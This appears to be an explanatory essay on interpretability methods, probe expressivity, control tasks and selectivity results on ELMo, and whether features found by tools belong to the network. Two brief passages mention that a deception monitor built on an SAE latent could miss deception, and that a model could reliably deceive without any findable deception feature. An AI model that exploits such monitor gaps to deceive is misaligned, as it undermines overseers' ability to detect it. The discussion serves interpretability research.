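# Probe expressivity, and whether discovered features belong to the model or to the tool

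## Trained tools for reading a neural network

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A network's internal state consists of far too many numbers for a person to read, so researchers usually train a second model to read them. The oldest tool of this kind is the probe, a classifier that predicts a property of a word, such as whether it is a noun, from the network's internal numbers for that word. Later tools split the numbers into parts, imitate a piece of the network, match the network to a proposed algorithm, or describe its state in English. Because all of these tools learn from data, a finding may reflect what the tool learned rather than what the network did.

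Part-of-speech tagging is a simple example. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to assign each word one of 45 grammatical tags using the internal representations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The probes were right about 97% of the time, but that accuracy alone doesn't show whether ELMo or the probe worked out the tags. A probe could score well even if ELMo's representations carried little more than the identity of each word. "The" is a determiner almost everywhere it occurs, and a probe trained on thousands of labelled sentences can memorize that fact, along with the usual tag of every other common word. For a word like "run", which can be a noun or a verb, the probe would also need some information about the neighbouring words, which it could combine by itself.

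### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network computes in stages, or layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and turns it into a new list. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a separate list for each token. The list at one layer for one token position is an activation: a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is typically in the hundreds or thousands. In a transformer, the design behind current chatbots, each layer adds to the activation and does not overwrite it:

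$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Attention brings in information from other token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position separately, using a wide row of simple units called neurons.

Most neurons don't stand for a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

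The usual response is the linear representation hypothesis, that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. If $\phi$ is the direction for some concept, the dot product $\phi \cdot h$ measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation $h$, and adding a positive multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should push the network's behaviour towards the concept. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network also has more features than the $d$ dimensions of its activations. At most $d$ directions can be perpendicular to one another, but when $d$ is large, far more can be nearly perpendicular. Features stored along these directions interfere little as long as few are active at once.

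Both hypotheses have support, but neither is settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites as evidence for linear representation the success of linear probes and experiments that change a model's behaviour by pushing along a single direction. It also lists features that networks store nonlinearly, and concludes that the hypothesis is a useful approximation, not a universal law. A toy calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows that polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they look. In it, a single neuron either fires or does not, and four features that never occur together each call for a different next token. The average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$ if the neuron fires for only one feature, and $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ if it fires for two. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds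 to two features, even where there is no superposition.

### Probes

A probe's input is an activation and its output is a label. Its training signal is a set of examples that people, or some other source, have already labelled. The network itself stays fixed throughout. A linear probe computes

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

where the matrix $A$ holds one direction per label, $b$ is a vector of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A multilayer probe inserts one or more rows of hidden units:

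$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$$

with $g$ usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The extra step matters. Suppose a property holds exactly when one of two directions is active but not both. No linear probe can compute that from the two directions, while a small multilayer probe can.

A tool's expressivity is the range of functions it can learn to compute from the activations it receives. A probe's expressivity grows with the number of hidden layers (depth) and the number of units in each (width). For a linear probe, it grows with the rank of $A$, the number of independent directions the probe can use. The amount of training data also matters, because a probe can only memorize words it has seen in training. Hewitt and Liang varied all of these, including the size of the hidden layers, from 1,000 units down to 2, and the training set, from 39,832 sentences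 down to 400. A probe starts from random weights and has no prior knowledge, so whatever it learns to compute comes from the labels or the activations.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Probes find only the properties that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It takes an activation $x$, rewrites it as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and tries to rebuild $x$ from them. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder is

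$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

and the decoder is

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here the matrix $W_e$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned numbers. Each unit $i$ is a latent. The encoder decides how strongly the latent fires, and $d_i$ is the direction that it then writes. Training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes activity, so that most latents stay at zero on any given input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. After training, a person or a language model names a latent after looking at the texts on which it fires.

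Researchers usually report two numbers for an SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active at once, and explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. Gradient descent can't minimize L0 directly because a count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the penalty on total activity is used instead. That penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should fire strongly. Two common variants avoid this shrinkage. Top-k SAEs keep the $k$ largest values and set the rest to zero, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each latent.

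An SAE becomes more expressive with a wider dictionary or a higher permitted L0. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations. They deliberately kept the encoder to a single layer, which has about the same power as the network's own MLP layers. Classical algorithms for the same task search for the best combination of dictionary entries separately for each activation, and the group worried that such methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the network itself cannot read. An SAE has no prior knowledge of language, but it makes the strong assumption that activations are sums of a few directions.

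A transcoder has the same architecture and a different target. Its input is what an MLP layer reads, and its output is a prediction of what that layer writes. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it on the loss

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $\|z\|_1$ is the total activity of its latents. An SAE offers a description of an activation, whereas a transcoder can stand in for the layer's computation. That is the attraction, since an SAE direction usually spreads over a great many neurons, and following it through the layer would mean accounting for every one of them. Width and L0 govern a transcoder's expressivity just as they do for an SAE. Cross-layer transcoders go further by giving each latent a separate decoder direction for its own layer and for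 every later one. A model with $L$ layers then needs $L(L+1)/2$ sets of decoder directions, or 171 for a modest 18 layers.

### Alignment maps

Researchers use probes and SAEs to look for features one at a time, and alignment maps to test a whole hypothesis about how a network solves a task. They write the hypothesis as a short algorithm with named intermediate variables. The alignment map is an invertible function that converts activations into new coordinates, some of which should correspond to those variables.

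*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a network small enough to check by hand. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden units hold the input pair rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" when the sum of the hidden units exceeds 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable, then combines them.

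We can test whether the first hidden unit represents the first variable by running the network on (0, 1) with that unit's value replaced by the one it takes on (1, 1). If it does, the network should output "true", since both variables are now 1. But the hidden units sum to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "false". If we instead undo the rotation, replace the first coordinate with its value on (1, 1), and rotate back, the network outputs "true". The network does store the variables, but along directions that match no single neuron.

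This swap is called an interchange intervention. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. In larger networks nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so Geiger and colleagues learn it by gradient descent, using the same agreement that IIA measures as the training signal.

The expressivity of an alignment map depends on which invertible functions the researcher allows. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) order these functions from least to most expressive. The identity map is the least expressive, because it leaves the neurons as they are and only chooses which ones to swap. Rotations and other orthogonal matrices come next, and they fit the linear representation hypothesis. Reversible neural networks are the most expressive, and the researcher can increase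 their depth and width. The map also has more freedom when each swap replaces more coordinates.

### Verbalizers

The newest tools are language models that take another model's activations as input and describe them, or answer questions about them, in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give the describing model, or verbalizer, a prompt with a few placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They rescale the target model's activations to match the length of the verbalizer's own, then add the two together at the placeholder positions. They train the verbalizer on about a million examples with known answers. These include questions about instructions the target model had received, yes-or-no classification questions, and requests for the text that came just before or after the activations.

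Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train natural language autoencoders without questions and answers. Each autoencoder is a pair of models trained together. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. Both models are first trained on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the source texts, which brings explained variance to around 0.3 to 0.4. The joint training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

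A verbalizer has the depth and width of a full language model, but its prior knowledge sets it apart from every other tool here. It normally starts as a copy of the target model, so it has learned from a vast amount of text before it reads its first activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that when a passage concerns a historical dynasty, the description may name a particular king whom the passage never mentions. A linear probe could not make that mistake because it has no prior knowledge of kings. A larger base model, more fine-tuning or richer input makes a verbalizer more capable still. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes enriching the input with activations from several layers and token positions at once.

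### The dilemma

If a linear probe fails to find a property, the network may not represent it, or may represent it in a form that no single direction captures. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes early studies that took low accuracy to mean the information was absent, or at least not present in a useful form. Neither conclusion follows if the probe was too simple to read the encoding. SAEs and rotations can miss properties for the same reason, because they also look for directions.

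A more expressive tool removes that worry but raises another, that the tool may learn the task itself. An activation is a lossless record of the input if different inputs always produce different activations. Some function can then recover the input from the activation, and with it anything the input determines, such as its parts of speech, its sentiment, or the number of times it contains the letter "e". Hewitt and Liang point out that, given a lossless encoding and enough training data, a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task. Raw text is itself lossless, and a good tagger can label its parts of speech very accurately, but that accuracy isn't evidence about the inside of a neural network.

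Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps different inputs distinct at every layer, if we ignore the rounding of numbers in a real computer. The activations of even an untrained network therefore contain everything that a strong enough tool would need.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* describes a "text-inversion" confound, in which a verbalizer reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and then answers by reading that text, as any language model could. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer such as theirs might infer things the activation does not encode, while probes and SAEs might miss what the network stores nonlinearly.

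In their work on alignment maps, Sutter and colleagues called this problem the "non-linear representation dilemma". Analysts who allow only linear maps may miss real structure, but without that restriction they have no principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

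## What it means to say that a feature belongs to the model

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of object called features: single neurons, directions in activation space, the dictionary entries of an SAE, and the nodes of a circuit (a subnetwork that explains some behaviour). Formal definitions tend to be stricter. For Barez and colleagues, a feature must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes a feature, at a first pass, as a correspondence between something inside the model and something outside it that the model uses to carry out a task. A probe's accuracy establishes that the correspondence exists, but not that the model uses it.

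### Five claims

"The model has this feature" can mean any of the following:

1. Some function computes the property from the input.
2. A given class of tool can decode the property from the activations.
3. Training made the property easier to decode than it was in the untrained network.
4. The network uses the property, so that changing what the activations carry about it would change the output.
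5. The property is one of the units in which the network computes: a variable that one step writes and a later step reads.

A probe can read a feature that the network doesn't use. For example, a small network might take two bits, $a$ and $b$, store both in its hidden layer as $h = (a, b)$, and output $a$. A linear probe can read either bit from $h$ with perfect accuracy. But the network doesn't use the second hidden unit to compute its output, so changing $b$ there never changes the output.

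Whether $a$ differs from $b$ is harder to decode. A linear probe would need a score $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ that is positive on (0, 1) and (1, 0) but not on (0, 0) and (1, 1). The two scores in each pair add up to the same total, $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$, which can't be both positive and not positive. The probe must therefore get at least one case wrong. (It can get the other three right by checking whether $a + b$ exceeds ½.) A multilayer probe with two hidden units solves the problem completely:

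$$\text{ReLU}(a - b) + \text{ReLU}(b - a) = |a - b|$$

This is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The probe carries out the comparison, and the network never does.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $a$ differs from $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable from the input | yes | yes | yes |
| Decodable by a linear probe | yes | yes | at most 3 of 4 cases |
| Decodable by a small multilayer probe | yes | yes | yes |
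| Easier to decode after training | no | no | no |
| Used by the network | yes | no | no |
| A unit of the computation | yes | no | no |

For the fourth row, we assume that the hidden layer started as a random linear mixture of the two bits. A linear probe can undo almost any such mixture, so both bits were decodable before training.

If a tool can decode a property perfectly from the activations, the property is computable from the input, because the activations are a function of the input. A property that is computable from the input can be decoded only if the activations preserve it and the tool is strong enough to extract it. If a network uses a property, some decoder for it must exist, since the later layers act as one. That decoder may not belong to the class the researcher chose, so a linear probe can miss a property that the output depends on. The network uses every unit of its computation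 on at least some inputs, but it can also use properties that aren't units.

A network can use a property that training did not make easier to decode, as this one does with $a$. Training can also help a probe find a property that the network ignores. Suppose $a$ were buried in a long text and training taught the network to extract it. If $b$ agreed with $a$ on nine inputs out of ten, a probe for $b$ could then reach 90% accuracy just by reading $a$, even if the layer stored nothing else about $b$.

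In large language models, even the third column of the table can be linearly decodable. The forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reports that linear probes can often detect whether exactly one of two unrelated properties holds (their XOR, or "exclusive or"). One of its examples is whether a prompt contains exactly one of the words "true" and "banana", which has no obvious use. Some commenters suggested that a model computes many such combinations early on because a later layer might use one of them. Others thought the XOR was a by-product. If a model consistently represents $a$ slightly differently depending on $b$, a linear probe may be able to detect the difference. If that explanation is right, restricting the probe to linear functions doesn't guarantee that the network uses what the probe finds.

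The same discussion describes a risk in training probes. If $b$ is 0 throughout the training data, "$a$ is 1" and "$a$ differs from $b$" have identical labels. A probe that learns the wrong one will look perfect on data where $b$ is 0 but get every answer wrong where $b$ is 1.

### Decoding and representation

Neuroscientists met this problem before AI researchers did. They train classifiers on brain scans to predict what a person is seeing, and often conclude that the brain region in question represents it. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. By a representation they mean an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of the information it carries. They reconstruct the reasoning behind the dictum from four premises:

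- Decoding reveals information that is latent in neural activity.
- If a population of neurons encodes something, there must be a way to decode it.
- A representation is a state that carries information in a format the system can use.
- Linear classifiers resemble the brain's own way of reading its signals.

It would follow that successful linear decoding is good evidence of representation. The third premise mentions format because the presence of information alone is too weak a test. The retina's output cells, for example, carry all the visual information the brain can act on, including whatever distinguishes one face from another, but not in a form that the next neuron could easily read.

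The fourth premise is the weak point. Neuroscientists already reject the inference for nonlinear classifiers, because these can extract information that the brain itself could not. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too. They use any combination of signals that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain combines them that way.

Their evidence comes from well-understood parts of the visual system. Neurons in the primary visual cortex, V1, encode the orientation of lines in columns about 2 mm wide, and classifiers can decode orientation from scans of V1. But a typical scan measures blocks of tissue more than 2 mm across, which is too coarse to pick out the columns. The classifiers must be relying on something else, perhaps slight unevenness in how the blocks sample the columns, or responses to the edges of the image. Motion is a worse case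 for the dictum, because one study they cite decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+, the area that specializes in motion.

Poor decoding is also unreliable evidence that a feature is absent. Classifiers failed to decode face identity from scans of certain face-sensitive areas of the macaque brain, although single-neuron recordings show that these areas represent it strongly.

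Successful decoding can also mislead researchers about the units a system uses. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. This works because binary and decimal map systematically onto each other, so success doesn't reveal which one the system uses.

Connecting decoding with behaviour can strengthen the evidence that the information is used. In a shape-discrimination experiment, two visual areas carried decodable information about the shape's category, but the information was stronger when people answered correctly in only one of them. Ritchie and colleagues consider this evidence useful but insufficient, because a region can carry information that correlates with what drives behaviour without driving behaviour itself.

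Researchers who study artificial networks can change an activation and run the network again. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses such interventions in an account of representation with three criteria. A set of activations represents a property, relative to some task, if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform the task, and if the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. A successful probe shows that the first criterion is met. To show that the second is met, researchers must reduce the information while changing as little else as possible, and find that the system then performs worse.

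The third criterion is meant to explain errors. Suppose a language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. If that is right, correcting the part of speech encoded in the activation should make the model classify the sentence as grammatical. In the two-bit network, $b$ meets only the first criterion, while $a$ meets all three. Forcing the first hidden unit to 0 when the input bit is 1 causes the same output error as a false value of $a$ would.

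The problem of expressivity still applies to these criteria. To reduce the information that the later layers can read, a researcher has to know how they read it, and usually nobody does. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers, and requires the intervention to reduce the information available to every plausible probe. She provisionally restricts these probes to linear ones that are no larger than necessary, but leaves open the full account of which probes are plausible. If two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can change one without the other, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

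*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a single task loses too much generality, since the same activations might count as a representation in one task and not in another. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success within a particular domain. Neither objection shows that a model uses information just because a probe can decode it.

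### Backup copies

Redundancy makes "use" harder to define. Suppose a network stores $a$ twice, and its output depends on the first copy unless that copy is missing, in which case it depends on the second. Erasing either copy alone doesn't change the output, so testing each copy separately would suggest that the network uses neither, even though erasing both would ruin the output.

Harding recognizes that backup mechanisms can cancel out the effect of an intervention, and suggests measuring its effect on the next layer's predictions as well as on the final output. That would help with the first copy. Whether the network uses the second copy depends on what "uses" means, since the copy has no effect on the output in an ordinary run but the network would rely on it after damage. Interventions can also mislead in the other direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that changing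 a chosen part of an activation can have the intended effect on behaviour and still give a false picture of how the model produces that behaviour.

### Features of the dataset and features of the model

An SAE learns from activations, which depend on the input texts as well as on the network. Suppose someone trains an SAE on the two-bit network using only inputs where $a$ and $b$ are equal. Every activation is then (0, 0) or (1, 1). With dictionary directions of length 1, the SAE can rebuild (1, 1) from separate latents for $a$ and $b$, at a total activity of 2, or from a single diagonal latent, at an activity of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$. The sparsity penalty favours the diagonal latent. This latent reconstructs the activations well, but it reflects a coincidence in the data, and the network still reads only the first unit.

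The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...* raises this worry about language models. Its author imagines a model that never saw Wikipedia in training, and an SAE trained on that model's activations for a dataset that includes Wikipedia. The SAE would probably find latents for Wikipedia's citation syntax, although the model had no reason to learn a direction for it. The example isn't clear-cut, because the model would have seen citations elsewhere, and the latent might be picking up something more general that the model did learn.

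In the post's second example, an SAE trained on a model playing the strategy games Civilization and Risk finds a latent that seems to mark strategic deception. But the model relies on a broader "power dynamics" feature, and the deceptions in those two games merely cluster in one direction. A monitor built on the latent would miss deception that arises from the broader feature in other settings. Training the SAE on the model's own training data wouldn't solve the problem, because a concept can be common in that data without the model using it.

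Both examples are hypothetical, and the author is worried but not certain. The post proposes a test in which someone is given five real SAE latents and five invented ones with similar properties, along with access to the network but not to the full dataset. If the latents belong to the model, that person should be able to pick out the real ones, because the weights should act differently on those directions.

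Another thought experiment from an online forum involves a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers reduce the request to fifty numbers describing attributes such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers use these numbers to draw the shapes. An SAE trained on the second half would probably learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", because one animal per drawing is a sparser description than fifty attributes. A wider SAE might also learn a latent for "fat giraffe".

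The evidence would support most of the five claims about "giraffe." It is decodable, and adding its direction to an activation would shift many attributes together and make the drawing more like a giraffe, which would suggest that the network uses it. But it is not a unit of the computation, because no step in the drawing layers depends on whether the animal is a giraffe. If someone set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the network would draw one even if its training data contained none, an ability that a reader could not infer from a list of animal latents.

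One reply in the same discussion was that language models are different because they perform a huge number of tasks, though only about one at a time, and a dictionary of limited size has to cover them all. The dictionary may not have room for a thousand kinds of animal, so it could represent them with fifty attributes instead. If so, the same network would yield attributes at one dictionary size and kinds of animal, such as giraffes, at another. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that an SAE simply reads off the network's own units.

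The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* gives a smaller example. A model that stores three colours and three shapes separately has six features, but an SAE with spare capacity could learn the nine combinations instead. In a discussion of the related post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a commenter objected that an analyst could notice such a structure in the activations without looking at later layers. The reply was that finding the structure there doesn't show that the model uses it, though its writer conceded that the post contained no conclusive argument.

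### Features as useful descriptions

Some researchers would decline to say whether "giraffe" really belongs to the network. They see SAE latents only as good tools for describing and steering activations. SAEs don't give a unique answer, which lends this view some support. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes that SAE features are underdetermined as mechanisms.

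Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) show in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the same system can be described with different variables without any loss of information. In the two-bit network, let $d$ be 1 when $a$ differs from $b$ and 0 otherwise. The pair $(d, b)$ contains the same information as $(a, b)$, because $a$ is 1 exactly when $d$ differs from $b$. So the network can equally be described as storing $d$ and $b$ and then comparing them. Flipping $d$ while holding $b$ fixed flips the output, as this description predicts. Under this description, the property that the network "never computes" is a variable in its computation, and so is the idle bit $b$.

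The last two rows of the table therefore depend on treating the two hidden units as the variables. An analyst who allows only linear changes of variable can rule out $d$, but needs a reason for the restriction. Geiger and colleagues note that if changes of variable are unrestricted, a theorem by Sutter and colleagues implies that, under mild conditions, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task that is small enough to fit in the network.

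They accept this as a minimal sense of "implements", but deny that every such description is a good explanation. A good one helps predict what the system will do in new circumstances. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces have the same expression, and whether the answer is the same for both pairs. If the child does this by comparing within each pair and then comparing the results, the ability should carry over to pairs of arrows. A contrived mapping fitted to the original examples would give no reason to expect that. Similarly, if further training wiped out the second unit of the two-bit network, the ordinary description would predict no change in the output. Under the alternative, the damage would be a change in both variables that happens to cancel out.

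A description may predict a network's behavior very well without corresponding to anything stored in the network. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system behaves as if it followed a rule without containing the rule. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because of a long search through possible continuations, without any internal variable recording the reason. Likewise, a search for features could fail to find a "deception" feature in a model that reliably deceives.

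If we treat features as useful descriptions, whether a feature belongs to the model depends partly on what the description is for, but some descriptions are still better than others. The giraffe latent is good enough for detecting drawings of giraffes, but predicting what the network will do with an animal it has never drawn requires the fifty attributes.

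## Control tasks and selectivity

An accurate probe may have memorized each word's usual tag, so Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring memorization separately. They train the same type of probe on the same activations for a second task with randomly assigned answers. The network can't have learned these answers, so a probe that gets them right must have memorized them. If this type of probe does almost as well on the random task as on the real one, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the network.

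### Building a control task

A control task needs structure and randomness. Structure means that a word has the same label wherever it occurs. Randomness means that the label for each distinct word (or "word type") is drawn independently of the others. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang draw a control label $C(v)$ for each word type $v$ from the 45 real tags, with common tags more likely than rare ones. They then relabel the whole corpus, including the test sentences, giving each word $x_i$ the label $C(x_i)$.

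Their other task is dependency edge prediction, or finding the word that each word attaches to grammatically. In "the dog barked", "the" attaches to "dog" and "dog" to "barked". The answer is a position in the sentence, and sentences vary in length, so a fixed random position for each word type wouldn't work. The control task instead randomly assigns each word type one of three behaviours: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

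Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Control accuracy has a ceiling, because no probe can know the random label of a word that it never saw in training. If a share $s$ of the words in the test text also occurred in training, and guessing succeeds with probability $c$, the ceiling is

$$s + (1 - s)\,c$$

For a small example, take the training sentences "The dogs bark" and "Some cats run", and the test sentence "The run tired some dogs". There are three tags, and the random draw gives these control labels:

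| | the | run | tired | some | dogs | cats | bark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag in the test sentence | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | noun | – | – |
| Control label | verb | determiner | noun | noun | verb | determiner | noun |

Only "tired" is new in the test sentence, so the ceiling is $\tfrac{4}{5} + \tfrac{1}{5} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 87\%$.

Suppose a probe can read only the identity of each word. On the control task it labels four words correctly and has to guess the label for "tired". On the real task it labels only three correctly, because it learned from "Some cats run" that "run" is a verb and so mislabels it here. If its guess for "tired" is right on both tasks or wrong on both, its selectivity is −20 points.

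Now suppose a probe can read only the part of speech. It gets all five words right on the real task. On the control task, it must give "the" and "some" the same label because both are determiners, and "run" and "dogs" the same label because both are nouns here. It therefore gets at least one word of each pair wrong, so its selectivity is at least 40 points.

### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the first of ELMo's two contextual layers, using the Penn Treebank, a corpus of newspaper text with hand-checked grammatical labels. These are some of their results for part-of-speech tagging, in per cent:

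| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on random ones. Its small advantage on real tags could easily come from memorization. Even the linear probe memorizes a great deal, reaching 71% accuracy on the random tags.

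Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers real accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 12 points, so most of those units were unnecessary for tagging. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to constrain a probe at the time, but it made the multilayer tagging probes slightly less selective. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and training on fewer sentences both increased selectivity at some settings. Part of the gain from using fewer sentences is automatic, because a smaller training set contains fewer word types, which lowers the ceiling on control accuracy.

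The results for dependency edges were less clear. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, for a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's prose gives 16.7, which its table lists for the version with dropout.) A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was slightly negative. Strong weight decay raised its selectivity to 6.2 but cut its accuracy on the real task to 90.5%. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe can't extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, and that a researcher might reasonably choose a multilayer probe despite its low selectivity. These selectivity figures aren't comparable with those for part-of-speech tagging, because it is easier to memorize one of three behaviours than one of 45 tags.

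### Comparing layers and untrained networks

Earlier studies found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but selectivity is higher for probes on the second layer. The table also includes an untrained network, which has random weights but receives ELMo's trained word embeddings (vectors that represent each word without its context) as input.

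| | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy | One hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer because it is closer to the word embeddings, and that the probe uses their identities to predict tags. The second layer's advantage in selectivity comes entirely from lower control accuracy. With the linear probe, control accuracy was 65.2% on the second layer and 71.2% on the first. This fits their explanation but doesn't show that the second layer represents parts of speech better, a question they leave open. The reversal didn't appear for dependency edges, where the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7) than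 on the second (6.2).

With a linear probe, part-of-speech accuracy is barely higher on ELMo's second layer than on an untrained network with random weights, and with a multilayer probe it is slightly lower. But words are harder to identify from the second layer than from the untrained network, so a probe that reaches similar accuracy there must be relying on something else, presumably something that training produced. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that training taught the layer nothing about parts of speech.

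Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, had already found that untrained networks do surprisingly well. They trained recurrent networks on several tasks, including language modelling and translation, and compared them with a network with random weights. With all the labelled data, about 50,000 sentences, the random network was only 3 points behind the best trained one on part-of-speech tagging. It was 8 points behind on supertagging, which uses 1,327 much more detailed grammatical categories.

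With 1% of the labelled data, the random network fell below every trained network on both tasks. It even fell below a simple rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. The best trained network lost just 2 points on part-of-speech tagging. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifier had been memorizing combinations of neighbouring words along with their tags, which takes a lot of examples. To test this, they trained classifiers to name a nearby word from a single activation, and the random network did better than all the trained ones. A random network thus keeps a good record of the input, and a probe with enough data can do the rest. (Researchers later used random networks to test sparse dictionaries as well.)

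### The argument from selectivity

The case for using selectivity to judge a probe depends on the following steps:

1. The network can't have learned the control labels, so the probe has to memorize them.
2. Control accuracy therefore measures the probe's own ability to memorize.
3. A probe that can memorize control labels may be answering the real task in the same way.
4. If real accuracy is high and control accuracy is low, the probe must be drawing on what the network represents about the property.

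The claim about memorization is sound. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) points out that the best possible solution to a control task is a look-up table that returns the label a word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new.

In a control task, a probe has to identify the word from its activation before it can recall the label assigned to that word. Control accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by running the same control task on trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with random weights. Accuracy was lower on the random copy, falling from 69.58% to 45.71% for a multilayer probe and from 48.75% to 35.76% for a linear one.

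Li and colleagues also tried prompting, which uses no separate classifier. It adds a trained prefix to GPT-2's input and reads the answer from the model's prediction of the next token. On the random network, prompting scored 13.14% on real part-of-speech tags, barely above the 12.58% from always choosing the most common tag, while the multilayer probe reached 47.89%. Prompting learned the least by itself on this test, but it also had the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained network, at 19.80 points against 24.43 for the multilayer probe and 40.81 for the linear one. The prefix works through GPT-2's own layers, so a high score on the control task may partly reflect what those layers can do with a word's identity.

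Differences in control accuracy are harder to interpret when comparing layers or models than when comparing probes. If two probes are trained on the same activations, any difference must come from the probes, but if the same kind of probe is trained on two layers, the difference may only mean that words are easier to identify from one layer than from the other.

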